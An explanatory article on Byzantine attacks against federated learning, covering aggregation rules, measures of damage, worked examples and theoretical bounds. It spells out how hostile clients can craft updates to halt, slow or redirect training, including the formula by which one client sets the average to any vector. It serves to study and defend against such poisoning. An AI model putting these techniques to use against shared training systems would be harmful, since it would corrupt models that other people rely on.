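# How Byzantine attacks damage federated learning: failed convergence, lost accuracy, slower training and directional bias

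## Federated training, Byzantine clients and four kinds of damage

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model and sends it back. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its most common algorithm. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists deployed examples, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

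The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check directly whether a change came from honest training, and a participant can send anything. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, after a parable about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Byzantine participants can stop training from converging (settling on a good model), make the final model less accurate, slow training, or push the model in a direction they choose. Studies often report a single accuracy figure, which may not show which of these has happened.

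### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which the formulas below write as a vector $w$. A loss function scores how badly the model does on given data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step against the gradient lowers it. Training consists of many such steps, and federated training groups them into rounds. In round $t$:

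1. The server picks a set $S_t$ of clients, the devices or organisations that hold data, and sends them the current global model $w_t$.
2. Each client $k$ trains on its own data and sends back an update $\Delta_k^t$.
3. The server turns the updates into one vector with an aggregation rule, AGG, and moves the global model by a step of size $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{AGG}\left(\{\Delta_k^t : k \in S_t\}\right)$$

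What the client sends depends on the algorithm. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), the client computes and sends one gradient $g_k$ of its own loss at $w_t$, so $\Delta_k^t = -g_k$ in the formula above. In FedAvg (federated averaging), the client takes many gradient steps on its own copy of the model to reach parameters $w_k$, then sends the displacement $\Delta_k^t = w_k - w_t$. The server then usually applies the combined displacement in full, with $\eta = 1$.

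The choice between FedSGD and FedAvg changes how much progress each round makes. McMahan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and counted the rounds it needed to reach 99% accuracy. With the data shuffled evenly among clients, FedSGD took 626 rounds, while FedAvg took 20, with each client making about 300 local steps per round. When most clients held examples of only two digits, FedSGD took 483 rounds and FedAvg took 229. A delay of 20 rounds would therefore double the number FedAvg needs on evenly shuffled data, but add only about 3% to the number FedSGD needs on the same data.

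The two-digit experiment is an extreme case of data heterogeneity, where clients hold different kinds of data and their honest updates therefore differ. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that attackers can exploit these skewed updates. It is harder to tell an unusual client from a hostile one when honest updates vary more.

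### What a Byzantine client can do

An honest client sends the update it computed. For a Byzantine client, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, simply replace the right-hand side of the formula with a star:

$$\Delta_k^t = \begin{cases} \star \ \text{(any vector at all)} & \text{if client } k \text{ is Byzantine} \\ \text{the update from its own training} & \text{if client } k \text{ is honest} \end{cases}$$

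Byzantine behaviour does not require malice. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, name crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels as causes.

Mathematical analyses usually assume a worst-case attacker. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that Byzantine clients can coordinate and that they know the aggregation rule and every vector the other clients propose. The server is reliable but does not know which clients are Byzantine. If a Byzantine client sends nothing, the server counts its update as zero, so an attacker can also use silence to influence the result. These analyses usually also assume that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine.

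Many actual attacks need much less knowledge. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, separates attacks by what they require. An attacker who sends random noise or flips the sign of its own gradient needs nothing from anyone else. Other attacks use the mean and spread of the honest updates to build a harmful vector that looks ordinary, and some also use the server's aggregation rule. An experiment that gives the attacker this knowledge is a demanding test of a defence, but it may overstate the danger from an attacker who sees only a few compromised phones.

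Attackers also differ in their access to the client. Shejwalkar and colleagues define a model-poisoning attacker as one who breaks into the client and writes the update directly. A data-poisoning attacker can change only the client's training data, and the client's own software then computes the update, which limits the updates the attacker can produce. Studies of attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is too high, and that the share should be at most 0.1% under data poisoning and 0.01% under model poisoning in systems with thousands to billions of devices.

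The Byzantine share of the whole population can also be misleading, because the server combines only the updates that arrive in one round. The attack model in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) therefore has a separate Byzantine share for every round. If 15% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws five clients at random each round, three or more of the five will be Byzantine in about 2.7% of rounds, or about five rounds in 200. Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round to avoid this.

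When clients participate intermittently, a defence's guarantee can fail to hold in some rounds even if Byzantine clients are a small minority overall. In the simulations of *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026), 15% of clients were Byzantine, yet when participation was very low, more than 21% of rounds did not meet the conditions for the defence's guarantee. The error remaining after long training rose, and sudden spikes appeared late in the run.

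### How the server combines the updates

Averaging adds the updates and divides by their number. It takes little computation, and in 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues described it as the only aggregation rule in practical use. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client can set the average to any vector it chooses. Robust aggregation rules are designed to limit that influence, though some require considerable computation.

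The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it discards the largest and smallest values, a fixed fraction $\beta$ at each end, and averages the rest.

With $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ may be Byzantine, Krum scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and selects the one whole update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$.

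Norm clipping shrinks any update whose length $\|\Delta\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The server multiplies such an update by $\tau / \|\Delta\|$ and then averages all the updates as usual. The reasoning in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) is that attackers who boost their updates to outweigh honest ones are likely to produce very long vectors.

In a made-up example with a single parameter, four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and one Byzantine client sends −20. The honest average is 1.1. Plain averaging over all five gives −3.12, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The median gives 1.0, as does the trimmed mean after it drops one value at each end, and Krum with $f = 1$ also picks 1.0. Clipping at a threshold of 2 turns −20 into −2 and gives an average of 0.48, which is in the right direction but less than half the honest average. The robust rules reduce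 the error but none of them recovers 1.1 exactly, and the kind of damage depends on what happens to the remaining error over hundreds of rounds.

### Four kinds of damage and their measures

Convergence failure means that training diverges, oscillates, or never comes near a good model however long it runs. It is visible in plots of the loss and the gradient norm over the training rounds. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient of the honest clients' average loss. When training works, both curves fall and then level off, with the gradient norm close to zero. A small gradient norm shows that training has settled, but for a neural network it does not guarantee that the resulting model is good.

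Last-round accuracy is a poor guide to convergence failure, since an oscillating model may end on an upswing. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) therefore reports accuracy in the last round, in the best round, and averaged over the last ten rounds. The best-round figure describes a model that an operator could have kept only if they had clean test data to identify it.

Performance degradation means that training converges, but to a worse model than the honest clients would have reached alone. The measure is the difference in final accuracy between the attacked run and an attack-free run. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), for example, averaging levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.65 to 0.68 when 25% of clients were Byzantine, compared with a clean reference of 0.84.

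Isolating the effect of an attack requires an attack-free run with the same aggregation rule. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier by FedSGD on evenly shuffled data from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With no attackers, averaging reached 82.35% accuracy and Krum 67.47%. Comparing Krum under attack with attack-free averaging would therefore blame the attack for 15 points that were lost to the defence. That comparison is still useful, but it measures the combined loss from the defence and the attack. Operators of a live system may have neither baseline. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider whose model reaches 80% cannot know that 85% was possible.

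Slowed training means that the model needs more rounds, computation or time to reach a given quality. The standard measure is rounds to target, the number of rounds needed to reach a stated accuracy or loss. McMahan and colleagues replace each point of the accuracy curve with the best accuracy so far, so that the curve never falls, then interpolate to find where it crosses the target. This removes noise but also hides all oscillation, so a run that reaches the target once and then collapses counts as a success.

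Wall-clock time to target also accounts for the length of each round, which a slow aggregation rule can increase even if the number of rounds stays the same. Both the round count and the wall-clock time depend heavily on the target. In the attack-free results of *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), one method needed 436.9 seconds to reach 79% accuracy on handwritten digits in one setting, and 198.6 seconds to reach 78% in another. With flipped training labels, the same method had not reached 77% after 2,106 seconds. This result gives a lower limit on the delay but doesn't show whether the run would ever have reached 77%.

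Directional bias covers both updates that consistently push the parameters one way and model outputs that lean towards results the attacker chose. The main measure of bias in the outputs is the attack success rate, the share of chosen test inputs for which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Such an attacker may not want to disrupt training. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), the attacker wants particular inputs misclassified but needs the global model to converge and perform well on everything else. Overall accuracy is then nearly useless for detecting the attack. Per-class accuracy helps when the target is a whole class, as in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), where the attacker seeks high error on a few classes and little effect on the others, partly to avoid detection.

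For the parameters, the measure is the angle $\theta$ between the combined update $u$ and the honest average $h$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\langle u, h \rangle}{\|u\| \, \|h\|}$$

Here $\langle u, h \rangle$ is the inner product, which is positive when the angle between the two vectors is below 90°. A small enough step along $u$ then lowers the honest clients' loss, whereas at angles above 90° it raises the loss. This holds exactly for FedSGD, where $h$ is the downhill direction itself. Blanchard and colleagues define a resilient rule similarly, requiring its expected output to have a positive inner product with the true gradient. An attack that shortens the combined update without turning it leaves the angle at zero, so the ratio of the two vectors' lengths is also needed.

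### Lasting error and error that shrinks with work

Lost accuracy and lost time are easy to define separately and hard to tell apart in data. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, supply the clearest way to separate them. They measure error by the expected gradient norm of the honest clients' average loss and split it in two:

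$$\text{total error} = \text{Byzantine error} + \text{optimisation error}$$

The Byzantine error is the error floor of the attacked system, and more rounds or more gradients do not remove it. In this setting it comes from data heterogeneity, because honest updates differ from one another and the aggregation rule cannot fully separate them from hostile ones. The optimisation error remains only because training has not yet converged, and it shrinks as the clients compute more gradients.

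Performance degradation means a larger lasting term, and slowed training means the other term shrinks more slowly. Convergence failure means the total never becomes small enough to be useful. The two terms mostly don't capture bias towards chosen outputs, because the average loss over the honest clients' data can stay low while the model does badly on a few chosen inputs.

Training can level off without any attacker. One of McMahan and colleagues' FedSGD runs reached 99.22% accuracy after 1,200 rounds and had not improved by round 6,000, while a FedAvg run with the same kind of network reached 99.44% after 300 rounds. A flat accuracy curve is evidence of lasting attack damage only when an attack-free run of the same algorithm levels off at a higher accuracy.

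Most experiments stop after a fixed number of rounds and report the accuracy at that point. This figure combines two effects that can't be separated afterward: how far the attack lowers the highest accuracy the model can reach, and how far the model still is from that maximum when training stops. An attack that lowers the maximum by ten points can therefore produce the same reported accuracy as one that leaves the maximum unchanged but the model ten points below it.

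An attack that Li and colleagues tested shows how real the ambiguity is. Each of $M$ Byzantine clients among $K$ sends the honest average multiplied by $-\epsilon$. The mean of all the updates is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{M}{K}(1 + \epsilon)\right) \times \text{honest average}$$

With 5 Byzantine clients among 20 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the factor is 0.625, so the model moves in the right direction but only 62.5% as far as it should. After 600 rounds of FedAvg on evenly shuffled CIFAR-10, accuracy was 76.18%, against 80.19% without the attack. The formula suggests a delay, but it is unclear from the final accuracies alone whether the model would have gained the missing four points with more training. The training schedule makes this harder to judge because the step size halved after round 200 and again after round 500, so a run that had fallen behind had to catch up in smaller steps.

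The obvious remedy is to train for longer. When that is impractical, the shape of the accuracy curve near the end of training helps, since a delayed run is usually still improving.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty clients train a classifier for the ten handwritten digits over 200 rounds of 30 seconds each, and the server averages their updates. One run has no attackers. In each of the other four runs, five clients are Byzantine and cause one kind of damage. Accuracy, in per cent, changes over the rounds as follows.

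| Run | Round 25 | Round 50 | Round 100 | Round 150 | Round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61 | 79 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Convergence failure | 38 | 22 | 41 | 12 | 27 |
| Performance degradation | 51 | 66 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Slowed training | 25 | 37 | 55 | 67 | 75 |
| Directional bias | 57 | 74 | 83 | 84 | 84 |

In the biased run the attacker wants images of a 7 to come out as a 1. The measures read:

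| Measure | No attack | Convergence failure | Performance degradation | Slowed training | Directional bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at round 200 (2.3 at the start) | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Gradient norm at round 200 (2.0 at the start) | 0.05, flat | 3.0, swinging | 0.4, flat | 0.4, falling | 0.2, flat |
| Best accuracy | 90% | 46% | 75% | 75% | 84% |
| Mean accuracy, last ten rounds | 90% | 24% | 75% | 74% | 84% |
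| Final accuracy against no attack | – | −63 points | −15 points | −15 points | −6 points |
| Rounds to 70% | 35 | not reached | 65 | 167 | 42 |
| Time to 70% | 17.5 min | not reached | 32.5 min | 83.5 min | 21 min |
| Rounds to 80% | 52 | not reached | not reached | not reached | 73 |
| Share of 7s read as 1 | 1% | 10% | 3% | 3% | 65% |
| Accuracy on 7s | 90% | 20% | 75% | 75% | 30% |
| Angle to honest average, round 50 | 0° | 120° | 30° | 0° | 30° |
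| Length relative to honest average, round 50 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

Convergence failure is easy to diagnose because the loss ends above its starting value and the combined update points in a direction that increases the loss. Even then, the accuracy figure depends on which rounds are measured. The same run has an accuracy of 46% in its best round, 27% in its last round and 24% over its last ten rounds.

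At round 200, the degraded and slowed runs cannot be told apart by overall accuracy, loss or accuracy on 7s. Neither has reached 80% accuracy, so the number of rounds to 80% does not distinguish them either. But between rounds 150 and 200, the slowed run gained eight points of accuracy while the degraded run gained none, and only the slowed run's gradient norm was still falling. If both continue to round 400, the degraded run stays at 75%, while the slowed run crosses 80% at round 250 and ends at 87%. The slowed run takes about 4.8 times as many rounds as the attack-free run to reach each accuracy level. The formula above gives a mechanism for this. If each of the five attackers sends the honest average multiplied by −2.17, the combined update keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.21 of its length, and in the simplest case progress slows in proportion.

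The number of rounds needed to reach 70% accuracy can mislead in the other direction, by making a lower accuracy ceiling look like slower training. The degraded run approached its ceiling exactly as fast as the attack-free run approached 90%. It took 65 rounds to reach 70% instead of 35 because 70% was closer to its ceiling, where the curve is flatter.

In the biased run, accuracy falls by 60 points on one digit but only six points overall. If nine classes are at 90% and one is at 30%, the average is 84%. The angle doesn't distinguish this run from the degraded run, because it is 30° in both. Identifying the effect of the push requires testing the model on images of 7s.

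### Several kinds at once

Real attacks seldom cause only one kind of damage. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2025) notes that Byzantine clients can lower accuracy and delay convergence together. Changing one setting of an attack can also change the kind of damage it does. In Li and colleagues' attack, with 5 of 20 clients Byzantine, an $\epsilon$ below 3 shortens the average update, while an $\epsilon$ above 3 reverses it. At $\epsilon = 100$, the server moves the model more than 24 times the proper distance in the opposite direction, and accuracy ended near 10%, the level of random guessing.

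Measured curves also tend to show several kinds of damage at once. In the comparison of aggregation rules in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025), Krum, the median and the trimmed mean converged noticeably more slowly, levelled off lower and fluctuated more than the method proposed there. A single number cannot capture all of these differences.

A limited training budget makes slower training even harder to distinguish from lost accuracy. If an attacker slows training as in the example, an organisation that can run only 200 rounds will deploy a model with 75% accuracy. Its users get a less accurate model, even though the error floor is unchanged.

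## Proofs about when training fails and how much error remains

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover any number of rounds and any attack, so it can establish whether an error floor exists and how high it is. But it needs assumptions about the attacker, the gradient noise and the differences between clients. Results that look contradictory usually differ in one of these assumptions.

### One client controls any weighted sum

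The lemma of Blanchard and colleagues about averaging covers every rule that multiplies each client's vector $V_i$ by a fixed non-zero number $\lambda_i$ and adds up the results:

$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

Plain averaging sets every $\lambda_i$ to $1/n$. Giving more weight to clients with more data changes the numbers but not the conclusion. Suppose client $n$ is Byzantine and wants the server to end up with some vector $U$. It sends

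$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

The server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the honest terms, which cancel, and $U$ is left. That is the whole proof.

A single client can cause all four kinds of damage. In an example with ten clients and one parameter, nine honest clients send 1 and the attacker wants an average of −1. By the formula, the attacker sends $10 \times (-1 - 0.9) = -19$, which makes the average $(9 - 19)/10 = -1$. Repeating this every round moves the model away from the optimum as fast as honest training would have moved it closer. Sending −9 instead makes the average zero and halts training, and sending −8 makes it 0.1, which slows training to a tenth of its speed. In a model with many parameters, the attacker can also choose a $U$ that points towards whatever behaviour they want.

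The lemma assumes that the attacker knows the other updates before sending its own, and that the server accepts a vector of any length. It also assumes that the server cannot tell which client to ignore, since setting $\lambda_n$ to zero would end the attack.

The attacker needs a large update more than it needs to know what the honest clients will send. If they had sent 0.8 instead of the 1 that the attacker expected, the average would have been −1.18, which misses the attacker's target but still points the wrong way. An attacker who knows nothing can send −1,000 and drag the average to −99.1. A lone attacker limited to small updates can do little. Norm clipping at a length of 2 turns −19 into −2 and leaves an average of 0.7. The required length also grows with the number of clients. Among 1,000 clients, the attacker would have to send −1,999, which any check on length would catch. The lemma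 is therefore decisive against averaging with no checks, but much weaker against averaging with a length limit. A limit does not help against enough attackers, however. If four of the ten clients send −2, the average is −0.2, and the model moves backwards again.

### The resilience condition and Krum's guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues then set out what a better rule has to achieve. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $F$ the server's combined vector when up to $f$ clients are Byzantine. The rule is resilient if, for some angle $\alpha$ below 90°,

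$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}F$ is the expected value of $F$. The inequality follows from a condition on distance. If $\mathbb{E}F$ lies within a distance $r$ of $g$, and $r$ is smaller than $\|g\|$, then the inner product cannot fall below $\|g\|^2 - r\|g\|$, which is the right-hand side with $\sin\alpha = r/\|g\|$. On average, then, the server still steps downhill.

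A rule could meet this condition on average while being useless in any one round, for example by returning 1,001 half the time and −999 the other half. A second condition excludes such rules by bounding the second, third and fourth moments of the combined vector's length in terms of the same moments for an honest gradient.

Picking the client vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others withstands one Byzantine client but fails against two that cooperate. Suppose eight honest clients send 1 and two Byzantine clients send −98 and −10. The −98 pulls the mean of all ten values to −10, and the mean minimises the total squared distance, so the server picks −10. Krum counts only the distances from each vector to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, so here it ignores the −98 and picks 1.

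In the easy case of the proof for Krum, the rule picks an honest vector, which is an ordinary noisy gradient. In the hard case, it picks a Byzantine vector, which must have scored at least as well as every honest one. Each honest vector has $f + 1$ clients outside its neighbourhood, and at most $f$ of these are Byzantine, so at least one other honest vector is farther from it than all its neighbours are. Distances between honest vectors therefore limit how far the chosen Byzantine vector can be from the honest ones.

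Krum is resilient if $2f + 2 < n$ and the gradients are accurate enough:

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta^2 = 2(n-f) + \frac{2f\,\big[(f+1)(n-f-1) - 1\big]}{n-2f-2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest client's gradient and the true one. This noise arises because a client computes its gradient on a sample of data.

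The second requirement is strict. With 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, $\eta$ is about 11.6, so the noise must stay below about 9% of the gradient's length. Averaging over more examples divides the noise by the square root of the number of examples. If the noise from one example is as long as the gradient, each client needs about 134 examples per gradient. If training then shrinks the gradient to a tenth of that length while the noise per example stays the same, each client needs about 13,400.

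With a fixed number of examples, the requirement must therefore fail as the model approaches a minimum. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that training reaches an "almost flat" region, where the gradient has a norm of at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. In this region, attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice. The result rules out runaway divergence but allows a lasting error. The proof also requires all honest clients to draw from the same data distribution, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a loss that curves upwards far from the origin.

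Some lasting error occurs even without an attacker. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that on some simple convex (bowl-shaped) problems, averaging finds the optimum, while Krum and the coordinate-wise median miss it even when every client is honest. In one of their examples, the gradients follow a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26. Adding clients doesn't remove the error, because the median of their gradients converges to about 1.26 rather than 1.5. They also trained on handwritten digits with each class half as common as the one before. With 16 honest clients and no attackers, Krum and the median learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data.

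### Small errors that add up over rounds

The main result of Karimireddy and colleagues concerns rules without memory, which use only the current round's updates. More exactly, it covers any algorithm whose output stays the same if someone shuffles, in every round, which client sent which gradient. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all belong to this class. Let $\delta$ be the Byzantine fraction, $\sigma^2$ the variance of an honest gradient and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss, so that a small $\mu$ means a shallow bowl. For every such algorithm there is a problem on which the expected loss after $t$ rounds exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

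$$\frac{\delta \sigma^2}{\mu}$$

The theorem requires the number of Byzantine clients, $\delta n$, to be at least $4(1 + \log t)$, which is 32 for a run of 1,000 rounds. It holds even if the clients' data doesn't differ.

A hypothetical example with 1,000 clients, 100 of them Byzantine, shows why memory of past rounds matters. Suppose first that every client follows the procedure, and that each one's gradient is 4 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 0. The true gradient is then 0.2. Now suppose that the 900 honest clients always compute 0, and that about 50 of the Byzantine clients send 4 in each round while the rest send 0. The true gradient is then 0. In both cases the server receives about fifty 4s and 950 zeros, so a memoryless rule must give the same answer in both and be off by at least 0.1 in one of them.

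An error of 0.1 is small in a single round, but it does not average out over many rounds as the noise from honest clients does. The model settles where the slope of the loss balances this error, which is $0.1/\mu$ from the optimum, and its loss there is $0.005/\mu$ too high. This excess is a negligible 0.005 when $\mu = 1$, but it is 5 when $\mu = 0.001$.

A server that remembers who sent what can tell the two cases apart. In the first, the 4s come from everyone in turn. In the second, 900 clients never send one. Karimireddy and colleagues use this information through momentum, a running average that each client keeps of its own gradients and sends in place of the latest one:

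$$m_t = (1 - \beta)\, g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, a client averages over roughly its last 100 gradients. In the first case, the standard deviation of the clients' messages falls from about 0.87 to about 0.06, and all the messages lie near 0.2. In the second case, the honest clients stay at 0, while attackers who stick to the old pattern average about 2 and stand out. Attackers can still send smaller errors that fit within the narrower spread, but these do less harm.

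With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient norm over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

This goes to zero as $T$ grows, so there is no error floor, though the $\delta$ term slows the decrease. The proof requires the same clients to be Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the Byzantine set can change from round to round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm in their setting, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot return under a new identity. Registration does not help much when the clients are phones that typically take part only once or twice, because there is hardly any history to average.

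The constants are also far from practical. The paper's own aggregation rule, centered clipping, limits how far any client's message can pull the result away from the previous round's. The proof covers at most 10% Byzantine clients, and its error bound includes a factor of 4,000, with no attempt to reduce it. The simulations were more encouraging, as momentum generally improved every rule tested on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients.

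### Why half the clients is the classical limit

If honest clients hold identical data and compute exact gradients, they all send the same vector. The server can then use the vector that more than half the clients sent, so attackers can affect training only if they make up at least half of the clients.

When exactly half the clients are attackers, this method fails, and so does any other that relies only on what the clients send. Suppose five clients send 0 and five send 100, and either group could be the honest one. Whatever number the server chooses, it is at least 50 away from the truth in one of the two cases. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the error as large as the attacker likes. Remembering earlier rounds doesn't help, because both groups can behave consistently for the whole run. More computation doesn't help either, because the server lacks the information it needs to identify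 the honest group. The breakdown point of any such method is therefore at most one half.

### How data heterogeneity lowers the limit

When clients hold different data, attackers no longer need half, because the server has to leave room for unusual honest clients. How much room depends on how much honest clients may differ, which Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $L_i$ be the loss of client $i$, $H$ the set of honest clients and $L_H$ their average loss. For every setting $w$ of the parameters,

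$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2$$

The left-hand side is the variance of the honest gradients. $G$ limits this variance at the best model, where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ limits how fast it grows away from that point.

Much of the earlier theory set $B$ to zero and assumed that a single cap on disagreement holds everywhere. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption excludes even fitting a line by least squares. For example, two clients might train a model $y = wx$ with one data point each, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their gradients are $w$ and 0, so the variance is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed cap when $w$ is large enough. The average gradient is $w/2$, whose square is also $w^2/4$, so the bound holds with equality for $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

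They then prove that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

The limit is the classical one half when $B = 0$, one third when $B = 1$ and one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. The guarantee covers every set of losses that fits $G$ and $B$, so an algorithm may still do well on a particular task beyond the limit.

The proof again builds two situations that the server cannot distinguish. It splits the clients into three groups:

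| Group | Number of clients | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $f$ | steep, lowest at a distant point $z$ |
| Middle | $n - 2f$ | nearly flat, lowest at 0 |
| Last | $f$ | steep, lowest at 0 |

The server receives the same messages whether the first or the last group is Byzantine, because the Byzantine clients behave exactly as honest clients with the same losses would. If the last group is Byzantine, the honest optimum is close to $z$, because the first group's loss is much steeper than the middle group's. If the first group is Byzantine, the honest optimum is 0. Any model the server chooses is far from at least one of these points.

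The value $1/(2 + B^2)$ comes from asking when $B$ allows such a story. Suppose the middle group is so flat that its gradients are practically zero. Among the $n - f$ honest clients, $f$ then send some gradient $s$ and the rest send nothing. The average is $\frac{f}{n-f}s$, and dividing the variance by the squared average gives

$$\frac{n - 2f}{f}$$

The definition permits this if the ratio is at most $B^2$, which rearranges to $f/n \ge 1/(2 + B^2)$. With 100 clients and 25 attackers, 25 honest clients have steep losses and the 50 in the middle group have flatter ones, so the ratio is $50/25 = 2$. Once $f/n$ reaches the threshold, the middle group's losses can be arbitrarily flat. A nearly flat loss has a tiny gradient even far from its minimum, so $z$ can move away without limit while the disagreement at the optimum stays within $G$.

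Below the limit, $B$ forces the middle group to keep some curvature, which caps the distance to $z$. An error floor remains. For a loss with curvature at least $\mu$, no algorithm can guarantee to get closer to the minimum loss than

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f\,G^2}{n - (2 + B^2)f}$$

For 100 clients with $G^2 = \mu = 1$, the formula gives these floors:

| Byzantine clients | Floor with $B^2 = 2$ | Floor with $B = 0$ |
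|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.058 |
| 25 | no finite guarantee | 0.063 |

Going from 20 to 24 attackers raises the floor by less than 40% when $B = 0$ but multiplies it by six when $B^2 = 2$. A system that copes with 20% Byzantine clients may therefore have almost no margin left. The floors are measured in loss and do not translate directly into accuracy. For neural networks, whose losses are usually not bowl-shaped, Allouah and colleagues bound the squared gradient norm instead, with $\frac{1}{4}$ in place of $\frac{1}{8\mu}$.

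Momentum doesn't remove this floor. It averages away noise, which changes from round to round, but updates from a client with unusual data differ from the other clients' updates in the same way every round. The permanent error here is therefore compatible with the vanishing error that Karimireddy and colleagues proved.

### How close real rules come

A lower bound would matter less if every known algorithm did far worse. Allouah and colleagues therefore also prove an upper bound, for gradient descent with any aggregation rule that has a finite robustness coefficient $\kappa$. The coefficient limits the squared distance between the server's result and the honest average to $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. If $\kappa B^2 < 1$, the excess loss after $T$ rounds is at most

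$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1 - \kappa B^2)} + e^{-\frac{\mu}{L}(1 - \kappa B^2)T} \times \text{excess loss at the start}$$

where $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature. The second term vanishes with more rounds, more slowly than it would without attackers, and the first is the floor. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n - 2f)$. Inserting that value gives a floor exactly four times the lower bound and the same breakdown point, so the theory is nearly complete for an ideal rule.

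Actual aggregation rules have larger coefficients. Allouah and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its closest neighbours before the main rule runs. Combined with the trimmed mean or Krum, it reaches the right order of error but tolerates a smaller Byzantine fraction than the theorem allows.

They tested this combination, using the trimmed mean, on least-squares regression with 7 honest and 3 Byzantine clients. Each honest client held a single, different data point, which is about as heterogeneous as data can be. Training ran for 40,000 steps and converged under each of four attacks, though more slowly than without attackers. Theory with $B = 0$ does not cover this task, so the experiment supports the richer description of heterogeneity, which allows $B > 0$. It is weaker evidence about the breakdown point, because converging under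 four attacks does not guarantee convergence under all attacks. With 30% Byzantine clients, the theorem allows such a guarantee only if $B^2$ is below 4/3.

In a second experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers reversed the sign of their gradients. Every rule tested failed to converge once the Byzantine fraction passed a quarter, well below the classical breakdown point of one half. The theorem also gives a quarter for $B^2 = 2$, but the match is only suggestive because exact values of $G$ and $B$ are hard to measure on real data.

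### Multi-Krum

Krum uses one update and discards the rest, including most of the honest ones. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the best scores, and practitioners tend to prefer it. Blanchard and colleagues proposed this variant but left open whether it is resilient when the server computes the scores only once. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

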